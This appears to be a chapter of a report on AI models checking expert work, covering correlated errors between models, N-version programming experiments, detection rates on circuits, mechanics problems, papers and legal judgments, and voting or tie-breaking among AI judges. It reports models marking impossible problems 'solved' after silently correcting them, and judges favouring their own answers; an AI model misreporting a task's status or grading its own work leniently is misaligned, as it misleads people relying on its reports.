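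Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. On Helm, when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often, a much larger effect than that of coming from the same company. On Hugging Face, the increase was about 5 points.

The pattern is different for code. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. They compared the number of tests that two programs both failed with the number expected if the failures were unrelated. On average, the overlap was well above chance, but stronger models had more distinctive failures. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least overlap, at 0.8 standard deviations above chance, compared with 2.4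 for one pair of weaker models.

These results may be compatible. An accurate model gets most multiple-choice questions right, and the ones it still gets wrong may be those with a particularly tempting wrong option. A program can fail in many more ways. Nogueira and colleagues also left out problems that nearly every program solved or nearly every program failed. It is not known which pattern holds for engineering calculations. Like programming tasks, they are open-ended, but a design code or a common simplification can make one wrong method especially tempting, as with a wrong option in a multiple-choice question.

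### A forecasting result that looks worse than it is

The highest correlation comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three amounted to "a single oracle with noise".

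That figure can't go into the false-agreement formula, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who know nothing and answer 50% every time both have an error of −0.5 when the event happens and +0.5 when it doesn't. Their errors therefore have a correlation of 1, even though they may not share any mistaken belief.

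All three models were biased toward overestimating the chance that events would happen. Spiro cites earlier work that put the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, which suggests that the models were unusually alike. But these models are now old, and the result is weak evidence of how often two current models would accept the same faulty calculation.

### Does a different model family help?

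Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested more recent systems, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across 15 models on a mix of fairly easy benchmarks, the average error correlation was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Errors were therefore only slightly less correlated between models from different families.

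Gorbett and colleagues studied how a reduction of this kind affects false agreement. They gave 15 freely downloadable models from five families a large set of true and false claims. To compare families, they used probes rather than the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers that derive a verdict from a model's internal activity.

With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, and false agreement occurred on 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, but false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

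The formula explains why the benefit was so small. Two of the five families contained only one model each, and both of those models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in cross-family pairs, which made such pairs look worse. Gorbett and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only the other three families. With the first type of probe, they found:

| Models in the pair | Error correlation | Overlap expected by chance | Extra overlap from correlation | False agreement |
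|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 0.36 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Different families | 0.30 | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |

About half of the false agreement came from the models' individual error rates and would have occurred even if their errors were unrelated. Choosing a model from a different family reduced only the other half, by about a fifth, which lowered the overall rate of false agreement by about one percentage point.

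The choice of models mattered much more, with false agreement ranging from 0.5% to 29% between pairs. Picking the pair with the lowest correlation could lead to more false agreement. On a set of simple factual statements, that pair had 4.9% false agreement, while the best pair had 0.6%. The least correlated models each made more errors, which outweighed the benefit of making different ones.

On average, a second model exposed about 40% of the better model's errors, somewhat less than in the example with a correlation of 0.3. The experiment may overstate or understate how well checking works in practice, because the models judged short, fixed claims without reasoning first, and many were much weaker than today's best systems. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model checks work the other has written, which they did not test.

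### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced this problem long before LLMs. In the 1970s and 1980s, some proposed having separate teams write versions of the same program, running all the versions together and using the majority result. In a related method, two programs operated the flaps and slats on the wings of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much.

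The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that determines whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had tested extensively.

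Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been unrelated, the programs' individual failure rates implied that this would happen on about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes involved geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, but more than one student forgot one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these errors. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the shared mistakes.

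Algirdas Avizienis, a leading supporter of the method, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual development process and too few acceptance tests, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answer in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. They also found no evidence that the critics had tested whether programs fail independently. A NASA group that included one of the critics later ran such a test on 20 other programs and also rejected independence.

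According to the reply, the experiment also showed that redundancy is useful, though far less so than if the versions had failed independently. A single version failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, while three versions using a majority vote failed on about 40. If their failures had been unrelated, that figure would have been about 1.

When failures are rare, it is hard to confirm that two systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming this for software that must almost never fail. The problem is milder for AI checkers. If two checkers each accept 1% of wrong work and their errors are unrelated, both will accept only one wrong item in 10,000. To confirm such a low rate, a firm would need to test them on tens of thousands of calculations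 that it already knew to be wrong.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. Across a million inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

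The excess of overlaps over chance is smaller for the AI programs than for the students' programs, but it looks small because one very faulty AI program accounts for most of the 115 expected overlaps. The smaller excess therefore doesn't show that AI programmers fail more independently than the students did.

Coding tools from different companies also made the same errors. Ron and colleagues found 158 pairs of programs from different tools in which both programs failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

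Most of these failures had a common source. Two parts of the specification require a program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them, so a program can report that they do not fit when they do. In another part of the specification, the wording allowed two ways of comparing angles, and some programs used a different one from the reference program.

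Taking the majority answer of three programs still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million inputs for one program to 131.

### Why the errors overlap

Researchers usually suggest three causes of correlated errors: some items are hard for everyone, models use similar methods, and they learn from similar data. The evidence is strongest for hard items.

Hard items can produce a high correlation between the errors of two checkers, even if the checkers have nothing else in common. Suppose two checkers share no training data and don't influence each other. Both reject the same 90% of wrong calculations, but the other 10% are so difficult that each checker independently has a 50% chance of accepting each one. Each checker then accepts 5% of the wrong calculations, and both accept 2.5%, which gives an error correlation of 0.47.

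Knight and Leveson's students differed in education and experience, yet had trouble with the same parts of the problem. Knight and Leveson later found that programs could fail together because of faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code. Nogueira and colleagues also found more overlap on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, than on ordinary tests. The overlap averaged 3.4 standard deviations above chance on edge cases, compared with 2.0 on ordinary tests.

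The hardest items can make a large group of models look more independent than it is. In a larger test, Chen found that all 67 models got the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems wrong, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on correlations between pairs of AI models predicted about 2%. Some of the 17 may reflect errors in the answer key or automatic grading, which would also make every model appear wrong. An earlier version of Chen's grader had scored one model 26 percentage points too low.

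There is also good evidence that models with more in common share more errors, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Models from one company may share an architecture, training data and fine-tuning methods, so Kim and colleagues' comparison cannot show which of these matters. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried a more direct measure of similarity. They took 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended questions and measured how much smaller two models' answers became when compressed together instead of separately. Answers with similar patterns compress better together.

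Models whose answers had less in common on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. The relationship was modest, but it held after Tieman and Markou controlled for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. Similarity in meaning between two models' answers may therefore be a poor guide to whether one will catch the other's mistakes.

Shared training data is a plausible cause of shared mistakes because developers train on much of the same public internet. If many web pages repeat the same wrong formula, models from several companies may learn it. Spiro found that the models' biases across five topics resembled those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT's release, which fits the idea that the models learned the biases from human writing. But with only five topics, the similarity could have been chance. None of these studies trained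 otherwise identical models on different data, so they cannot show how much doing so would reduce the correlation.

If two systems make the same mistakes because they were trained on the same data, a model trained on other sources could help. If they do so because the item is difficult, a new method or more information may help more than another model. But a new method does not expose an assumption it shares with the old one, as Yang and Wang noted of their two solvers.

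### What a different underlying model buys

The Institution of Structural Engineers' rule against sharing an underlying model on larger structures mainly protects against using one model twice. Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest that this is worthwhile. When they combined five programs by majority vote, groups drawn from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, compared with 24% for groups from a single model.

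Moving to another family brings a smaller benefit when the alternative is a different model from the same family. In the example with error rates of 10% and 5%, suppose that replacing the better checker with one from another family reduces the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Out of 1,000 wrong calculations, the number that both checkers accept then falls from about 29 to 22. But if the new checker is less accurate and accepts 8% of wrong calculations instead of 5%, the number rises back to about 29. A firm that chooses a weaker model just because it is different can easily lose the whole benefit.

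The rule still costs little compared with a structural error, but it would be more useful if the firm also required the second model to be about as accurate as the best one available. Even then, a different name doesn't prove that the second model is different, as the Google and Writer example suggests.

The rule also allows both models to be given the same mistaken description. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers deal with shared design faults by looking for ways all the copies could fail together and changing the design to prevent them, rather than relying on redundancy alone. For the 8 m beam, the obvious shared weakness is the description of its supports. If the second model were given the connection drawing instead of the designer's summary, it could catch an error that switching to a different model might not reveal.

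## How many errors AI checkers catch in expert work

Researchers have measured how often individual AI checkers make mistakes when checking circuit designs, engineering problems, scientific papers and legal judgments. The results range from nearly perfect to very poor, and some tests measured missed errors but not false alarms.

### Circuit designs

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether models could review circuit designs without running them. Hardware engineers describe a circuit in code, often in the language Verilog, and simulate it before manufacture. Mahmud collected 114 pairs of short Verilog modules. Both modules in a pair had the same specification, but one contained a bug. In 97 pairs the bug was a mistake by an AI code generator, and in the other 17 an engineer had inserted it. Mahmud simulated the modules to confirm which one in each pair worked.

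Each of 12 models saw the specification and one module at a time, and had to call the module correct or buggy. Six of them show the range of results:

| Model | Buggy modules accepted | Correct modules rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

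Every model except Llama accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy modules. False rejections were much more common than missed bugs, with 325 compared with 59 across the 12 models. Models misapplied the rules of Verilog, objected to legal code, or invented requirements that were not in the specification.

A low miss rate is less impressive if the model rejects most of the modules it checks. Llama rejected 74% of the buggy modules but identified the actual defect in only 41%. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with a faulty reset, but they flagged a legal piece of code instead of the reset. An engineer who checked the flagged code could easily dismiss the objection and pass the module. Such cases were rare among the strongest models.

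Models did better when they reasoned before deciding. The five that typically answered in under 100 tokens (words or parts of words) rejected between 29% and 59% of the correct modules. The seven that used more tokens rejected between 2% and 16%. In Mahmud's standard format, models had to give their verdict before their reason, and some then argued against their own verdict. Gemma 4, for example, called a module correct and then explained why it was buggy.

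Mahmud then reversed the order, telling the models to trace the circuit step by step before deciding. GPT-4.1's false rejections fell from 59% to 19%, but its missed bugs rose from 2% to 9%. Gemma 4's false rejections fell from 39% to 16% with no increase in missed bugs. Asking for the same step-by-step analysis after the verdict did not help.

Asking one model five times and taking the majority verdict did not help either, because the model usually gave the same verdict every time. Combining different models was more useful. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 of the 228 modules and were right about 217 of them. The two errors were a buggy module that both accepted and a correct module that both rejected. All 12 models rejected that correct module, but Mahmud found that its specification did not match the reference design, so the rejections may not have been mistakes.

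A firm using these two models would need a rule for when they disagree. If it rejected every module that either model flagged, it would miss 1 bug and reject 7 correct modules. If it rejected only modules that both flagged, it would miss 4 bugs and reject 1 correct module. Sending the 9 disputed modules to a simulator would leave only the 2 errors that both models made.

The designs were small, between 6 and 134 lines long with a median of 22, so the results are weak evidence about large circuits, where bugs can come from the way many modules interact. Some of the correct modules may also have been in the models' training data.

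### How many flags are real

Half of the modules in Mahmud's test were buggy, but most of the work that reaches a checker in an engineering firm should be right. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 calculations are wrong, and that a checker catches 90% of the wrong ones and rejects 20% of the correct ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Correct | 190 | 760 | 950 |
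| All | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

The checker raises 235 flags, but only 45 (19%) are real errors. It is still useful because the share of wrong calculations falls from 5% before the check to 0.7% among those that pass. However, someone has to investigate all 235 flags to find the 45 errors.

In general, if a share *π* of the work is wrong, and the checker catches a share *d* of the wrong work and rejects a share *f* of the correct work, then

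share of flags that are real = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

When errors are rare, the false-rejection rate *f* affects the number of flags much more than the detection rate *d* does. In this example, raising *d* from 90% to 100% would add 5 real flags, while halving *f* would remove 95 false ones. If only 5 of the 1,000 calculations were wrong, the original checker would still raise about 200 flags, and only 2% of them would be real.

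Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.4 missed the same share of bugs in Mahmud's test. If their rates held for these 1,000 calculations, each would catch about 48 of the 50 errors. But Claude Haiku 5.5 would raise about 65 flags, 74% of them correct, while GPT-5.4 would raise about 323, 15% of them correct.

### Noticing that a problem is impossible

A checker can also notice an error and fail to report it clearly, as Claude Opus 5 did with the impossible beams described earlier. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) studied this with 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid version and an impossible version that differed in one value or statement.

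Some problems involved a beam resting on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. In one, the loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm. The valid version includes a gauge reading that agrees with this, but in the impossible version the gauge shows the same end moving down by 2.84 mm. Other problems involved overloaded beams and overspeeding disks like those in the earlier experiment, a curved strip too shallow to snap through, and a disk described as tight on its shaft after a test had loosened it.

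Yang and Wang solved each problem with two separate numerical methods, which had to agree to within one part in a million on every graded answer. For three of the five kinds of problem, they also confirmed every impossibility with OpenSees, a structural simulation program written by others. They discarded problems where another reading of the wording would noticeably change the answer. However, the two numerical methods relied on the same physical theory.

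Fourteen models received the problems without warning that some might be impossible, and had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve". Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 7. Ten of the 14 models never rejected a valid problem. The openly available gpt-oss-120b rejected 14 valid problems and 10 impossible ones, but only on the grounds that the calculations were too hard to do by hand.

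Three recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 of the 90 impossible problems they received. The model pointed out the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 it then corrected the problem, answered the corrected version and reported the original as "solved". Fable 5.1, for instance, wrote that the impossible gauge reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, set it aside and gave the right answer for a beam with a lifted end.

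An engineer reading that reply would see the warning, but a program reading only the status would miss it. In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared only in the prose, outside the structured answer that a program would normally use.

The available statuses seem to have been part of the cause. "Cannot solve" awkwardly describes a problem the model has just corrected and solved. When Yang and Wang offered "flawed" instead, and asked the model to name and explain the defect, Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, compared with 12 under the old format in a run at about the same time. Opus 4.8's rejections rose from 9 to 30. The new format may also have made models check more carefully, since Opus 4.8 had pointed out the flaw in only 8 of its 23 earlier misses.

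The change also reduced the number of valid problems solved, from 24 to 19 for Opus 4.8 and from 29 to 25 for Sonnet 5.5. Yang and Wang mention two other possible causes that they did not test. One is that scoring models only on correct answers does little to encourage them to decline a question. The other is that models sometimes comply with requests they can recognize as nonsensical.

Opus 5's results also varied between runs. It rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in its first three runs, but only 12 in a run about a day later with the same prompts. Yang and Wang could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether this was ordinary variation. A firm that tested the model only once could therefore badly misjudge how well it works.

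Models did much better when asked directly to check a solution. Yang and Wang had 13 models review 21 worked solutions to standard mechanics problems, each with one planted error, as well as the correct versions. Twelve models found between 19 and 21 of the errors, and Haiku 4.5 found 14. The models raised only two false alarms in 273 reviews of correct solutions. This is the most encouraging evidence for AI checking of engineering calculations, although it covers only textbook problems and solutions with a single error. The contrast with the impossible problems suggests that a checker should be told to question the problem as well as the solution.

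### Errors planted in scientific papers

Reviewing a scientific paper is more open-ended, because a paper can have many flaws and no one has a complete list of them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and counted how many each AI system found. The errors included statistical mistakes, unsupported claims about causes, and missing information.

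The best single system, GPT-5.5 with a high level of reasoning, caught 71 of the errors. It made 512 comments, so a reader would have to read through about 440 others, or 44 per paper. Some of these may have been valid, since the original papers had their own flaws, but Litvak did not measure false alarms. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 made 704 comments and caught 66 errors.

Together, the general-purpose models caught 91 errors, and adding two commercial review tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times did not find any more, so the gain came from using different models. Pooling counts an error as caught if any model mentions it, but it also collects every model's false alarms. The nine general-purpose configurations in Litvak's results made 3,211 comments, or about 320 per paper. Many must have been duplicates, but a reader would still have far more comments to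 sift through than with GPT-5.5 alone.

Litvak used a model to decide which comments matched a planted error and checked only some of the model's decisions. Small differences between systems are therefore weak evidence that one catches more errors than another.

### Adding algebra software, code and cited papers

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools help. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Some errors were in citations, numbers or mathematics, and others were more general, such as contradictions between the abstract and the main text.

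They compared ordinary models with Skepthical, a reviewer they had built themselves. Skepthical checks equations with algebra software, checks numbers by running code, and retrieves cited papers to see whether they support the claims. They also tested Claude Code, which lets a Claude model run programs and download papers if it chooses to. The detailed prompt in the table contained Skepthical's own reviewing instructions:

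| Reviewer | Astrophysics: citation errors caught | Astrophysics: all errors caught | Machine learning: citation errors caught | Machine learning: all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 22.2% | 60.5% | 28.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 18.2% | 61.3% | 57.8% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 20.9% | 53.3% | 57.8% | 72.2% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 26.7% | 61.0% | 60.0% | 73.3% |
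| Skepthical | 46.7% | 70.6% | 53.3% | 76.7% |

Running code raised Opus 4.7's detection rate on the astrophysics papers from 79% to 91% for numerical errors and from 55% to 71% for mathematical ones. It brought no significant gain on the machine learning papers, which had fewer equations.

Claude Code could have retrieved the cited papers but never did. Skepthical always tries to retrieve them, which probably explains its large lead on citation errors in astrophysics. It had no such lead in machine learning, perhaps because the models had already learned more of that literature in training.

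Skepthical's overall advantage is less certain. It combines models from three companies, so some of its success may come from pooling them. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 alone a shorter version of the detailed prompt, it caught 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning. Neither figure differed significantly from Skepthical's.

To measure false alarms, they gave each system the original papers and calculated what share of its flags were clearly false. The share was 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning for Skepthical, and ranged from 3.4% to 22.7% for ordinary models with the detailed prompt. These figures can't be compared with Mahmud's, which are the share of correct designs that a model rejected.

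Flags for mathematical errors were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics module to judge these flags, which may have made Skepthical look better than it was.

### Grading legal judgments

The worst result comes from law. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, used the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates receive the facts of a case and draft a judgment. Three models each wrote one, and the official examining committee graded them. GPT-4o also graded them, using the committee's criteria and a correct legal analysis for comparison:

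| Author of the judgment | Committee's score out of 100 | GPT-4o's score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o would have passed three judgments that the committee failed. It also gave the best and worst judgments similar scores. The two sets of scores were fairly close on language but far apart on substance. For the use of legal provisions, the committee gave every judgment 0 out of 30, while GPT-4o gave each one 28. The judgments cited irrelevant provisions and some that did not exist. Even to the committee, the judgments initially seemed legally sound.

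GPT-4o did much better on formalities. In a separate test of 101 cases, it was right about 98% of the time on yes-or-no questions such as whether the person appealing had sent the other side a copy of the appeal. A model may therefore be useful for checking the procedural parts of a legal document even if it can't judge the argument.

Three judgments are far too few to estimate an error rate, and because all three failed, Karp and colleagues could not measure how often GPT-4o would reject a good judgment. All the models are also old. Newer models are much better at rejecting impossible engineering problems and may also be better at grading legal work, but how closely they would agree with the committee is still unknown.

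### Planted and natural errors

A checker's detection rate on planted errors depends on how hard those errors are to find. The models found nearly all the errors in Litvak's first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler. GPT-5.5's score of 71 out of 100 therefore partly reflects how difficult Litvak made the test, and it doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 would find 71% of the errors in an ordinary psychology paper.

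Mahmud directly compares planted and natural errors. For 42 of the circuit designs, the study had both a real bug from an AI code generator and a planted bug made by changing a single operation or value. Across the 12 models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). This may be because a planted bug stands out from the correct code around it, while a code generator's mistake is part of code generated to look right.

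If the same were true of calculations, tests with planted errors would make checkers look too good. Suppose a firm finds that its checker misses 10% of planted errors, but it misses 30% of real ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 calculations, the checker would pass 15 wrong calculations instead of the 5 the firm would expect.

Natural errors have their own problems. Someone has to confirm that they really are errors. Mahmud started with 120 pairs of designs, but in six of them the supposedly buggy module had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of the missed bugs in the original set. A collection of natural errors also contains only mistakes that a person or test has already found, and the ones no one has noticed may be the ones that AI checkers miss too.

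### Errors of omission

In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took and every participant they excluded. Without it, a reader can't rule out that they tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about the missing statement.

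Litvak cites an earlier test, AbsenceBench, in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when they had both the original and the edited document, whereas a reviewer normally has only the edited one.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a checklist of required information could make this easier. Yang and Wang also gave models 20 flawed versions of standard mechanics problems, some of which lacked necessary data. Opus 5 rejected 8 of them when the prompt didn't warn it about flaws. When the prompt told it to look for missing, contradictory or impossible data and offered "flawed" as a status, it rejected 17 and still raised no false alarms. Yang and Wang did not report results separately for the problems with missing data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement involved omissions.

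An engineering firm could write such a checklist for common calculations, including items such as support conditions, load cases and ground data. For the 8 m beam, the checker would have to find a source for the support conditions before it could approve either answer. The checklist would not help with an omission its author had not thought of.

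## Whether a third AI, a vote or a discussion can settle a disagreement

When two models disagree and no external verifier can settle the dispute, people often ask a third model to break the tie, have a larger panel of models vote, or have the models read each other's answers and try to agree.

### Breaking a tie

Suppose Models A and B give different answers to a question with only two options. Model C's answer must match one of theirs, so C's answer always wins a majority vote. When A and B disagree on such questions, the vote is therefore as accurate as C alone.

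C's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will do on these questions, because the questions models disagree on are usually harder. Suppose that every model correctly answers 800 easy questions out of 1,000 two-option questions, and that each model independently has a 60% chance of being right on each of the other 200. Each model is then right 92% of the time overall. A and B disagree on about 96 of the hard questions, and C gets only 60% of those right. A and B also agree on the wrong answer to about 32 questions, so C isn't consulted on them. Using all three models raises accuracy from 92% to 93%.

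If the third AI, C, were much stronger than A and B, it would settle more disputes correctly, but there would then be little reason to consult A and B. Their votes would change the result only when they agreed with each other against C.

The choice of C matters because some models are much better than others at picking the correct answer. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers labelled for correctness. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each matched the label 96% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-5.4 and 67% for GPT-4o. Guessing would give about 50%. Real disputes can be harder, because A and B may both be wrong.

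If the judges apply different standards, choosing the tie-breaker also means choosing a standard. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three models graded the same work pass or fail. Claude passed 63.5% of it, GPT-5.4 53.6% and Gemini 41.7%. When Claude and Gemini disagree, GPT-5.4 decides, and a stricter or more lenient third judge would decide some of those cases the other way.

A tie-breaker can still help if it makes up for a weakness in the other models. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes a system that detects harmful posts on German social media. Its three extra voters affect the result only when the six main voters are split, which happened on 3.5% to 7.1% of posts, depending on the task. In one task the extra voters reversed 71% of the contested decisions, nearly always by moving a post out of the most common category. Leaving them out lowered the system's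 F1 score by 2.3 to 8.3 points across the tasks, though part of the drop came from having fewer votes.

Sometimes even a stronger model can't settle a disagreement. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) looked at 40 proofs that a group of cheaper models and a human grader had marked differently. GPT-5.5 graded them again without seeing either mark, and agreed with the human only slightly more often than with the models. According to its explanations, the mark typically depended on one technical decision, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. That depends on the marking standard, which even a better mathematician would need to be told.

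### What a vote adds

The case for larger panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter has a better than even chance of choosing the right one of two options, and the voters' errors are independent, the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows, approaching 100%. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority in a panel of three is right 78% of the time, in a panel of nine 90%, and in a panel of 25 about 98%.

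The theorem also implies that adding voters lowers accuracy when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote among three is right 35% of the time, and among nine only 27%. Voting therefore reduces accuracy on questions where most models share a misconception.

Correlated errors weaken the effect of adding voters. Suppose *k* voters' errors each have variance *σ*² and an average correlation of *φ* between pairs. The variance of their average error is then *σ*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)/*k*. For *n* independent voters it would be *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes the panel is worth:

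effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Nine votes are worth nine independent votes when *φ* is 0, but only one when *φ* is 1. Adding voters can never raise the panel's worth above 1/*φ* independent votes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

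The panel was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli estimated that it would have reached about 94% if the models had made the same kinds of errors independently. The best single model scored 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. A firm would need marked examples to identify the best model, but it could then drop the other eight. Giving more weight to the more accurate models barely helped.

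When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented. But if their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong about once in 5,000 times instead of once in 11.

Some of the errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the "correct" answer was only the majority's opinion. People's labels were also correlated, and Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to about six independent votes on the main dataset. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the nine models were equivalent to only 1.99 independent votes on another test whose answers were fixed in advance. The panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The figures also may not apply to engineering calculations.

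### Order, length and authorship

A third model that reads both answers before choosing can weigh the reasoning, but features unrelated to quality can also affect its choice.

The order of the answers can change an AI judge's verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models compared summaries of 200 news articles, with each pair shown in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. The judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt.

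The summaries were very similar and almost equal in length, so the judges had little else to base a verdict on. Reversals should be rarer when one answer is plainly wrong. Zarei and colleagues cut the number of order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65% by letting the judge call the summaries equal and asking it to assess each criterion before deciding.

Norman and colleagues showed models each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from 50%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Qwen also gave almost exactly the same verdicts when asked again, so swapping the answers reveals this bias but repeating the question doesn't.

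If a judge's verdict changes when the two answers are shown in the opposite order, it is no better than a coin toss, because the judge has picked each answer once. A verdict that stays the same isn't necessarily reliable either. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference answer on only 60% to 69% of the pairs where their choice stayed the same.

The evidence on whether judges favor longer answers is mixed. In the news experiment, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons in which the judge chose a winner. When the researchers held every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the figure fell to 57%. Some of the original preference may have been justified, because a longer summary can include more of the article. Norman and colleagues had 21 judges compare answers to general questions and found almost no relationship between length and verdict in any of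 them. Length may matter mainly when the judge can't find a more important difference.

A judge may also favour its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges ranked them, and favoured answers from its own model family by about as much. Hiding which model wrote each answer did little to prevent this. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no sign of family favouritism in a different set of answers, and Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in theirs. The bias seems to depend on the models and the task, but the risk is easy to avoid by choosing a tie-breaker from a family other than A's or B's.

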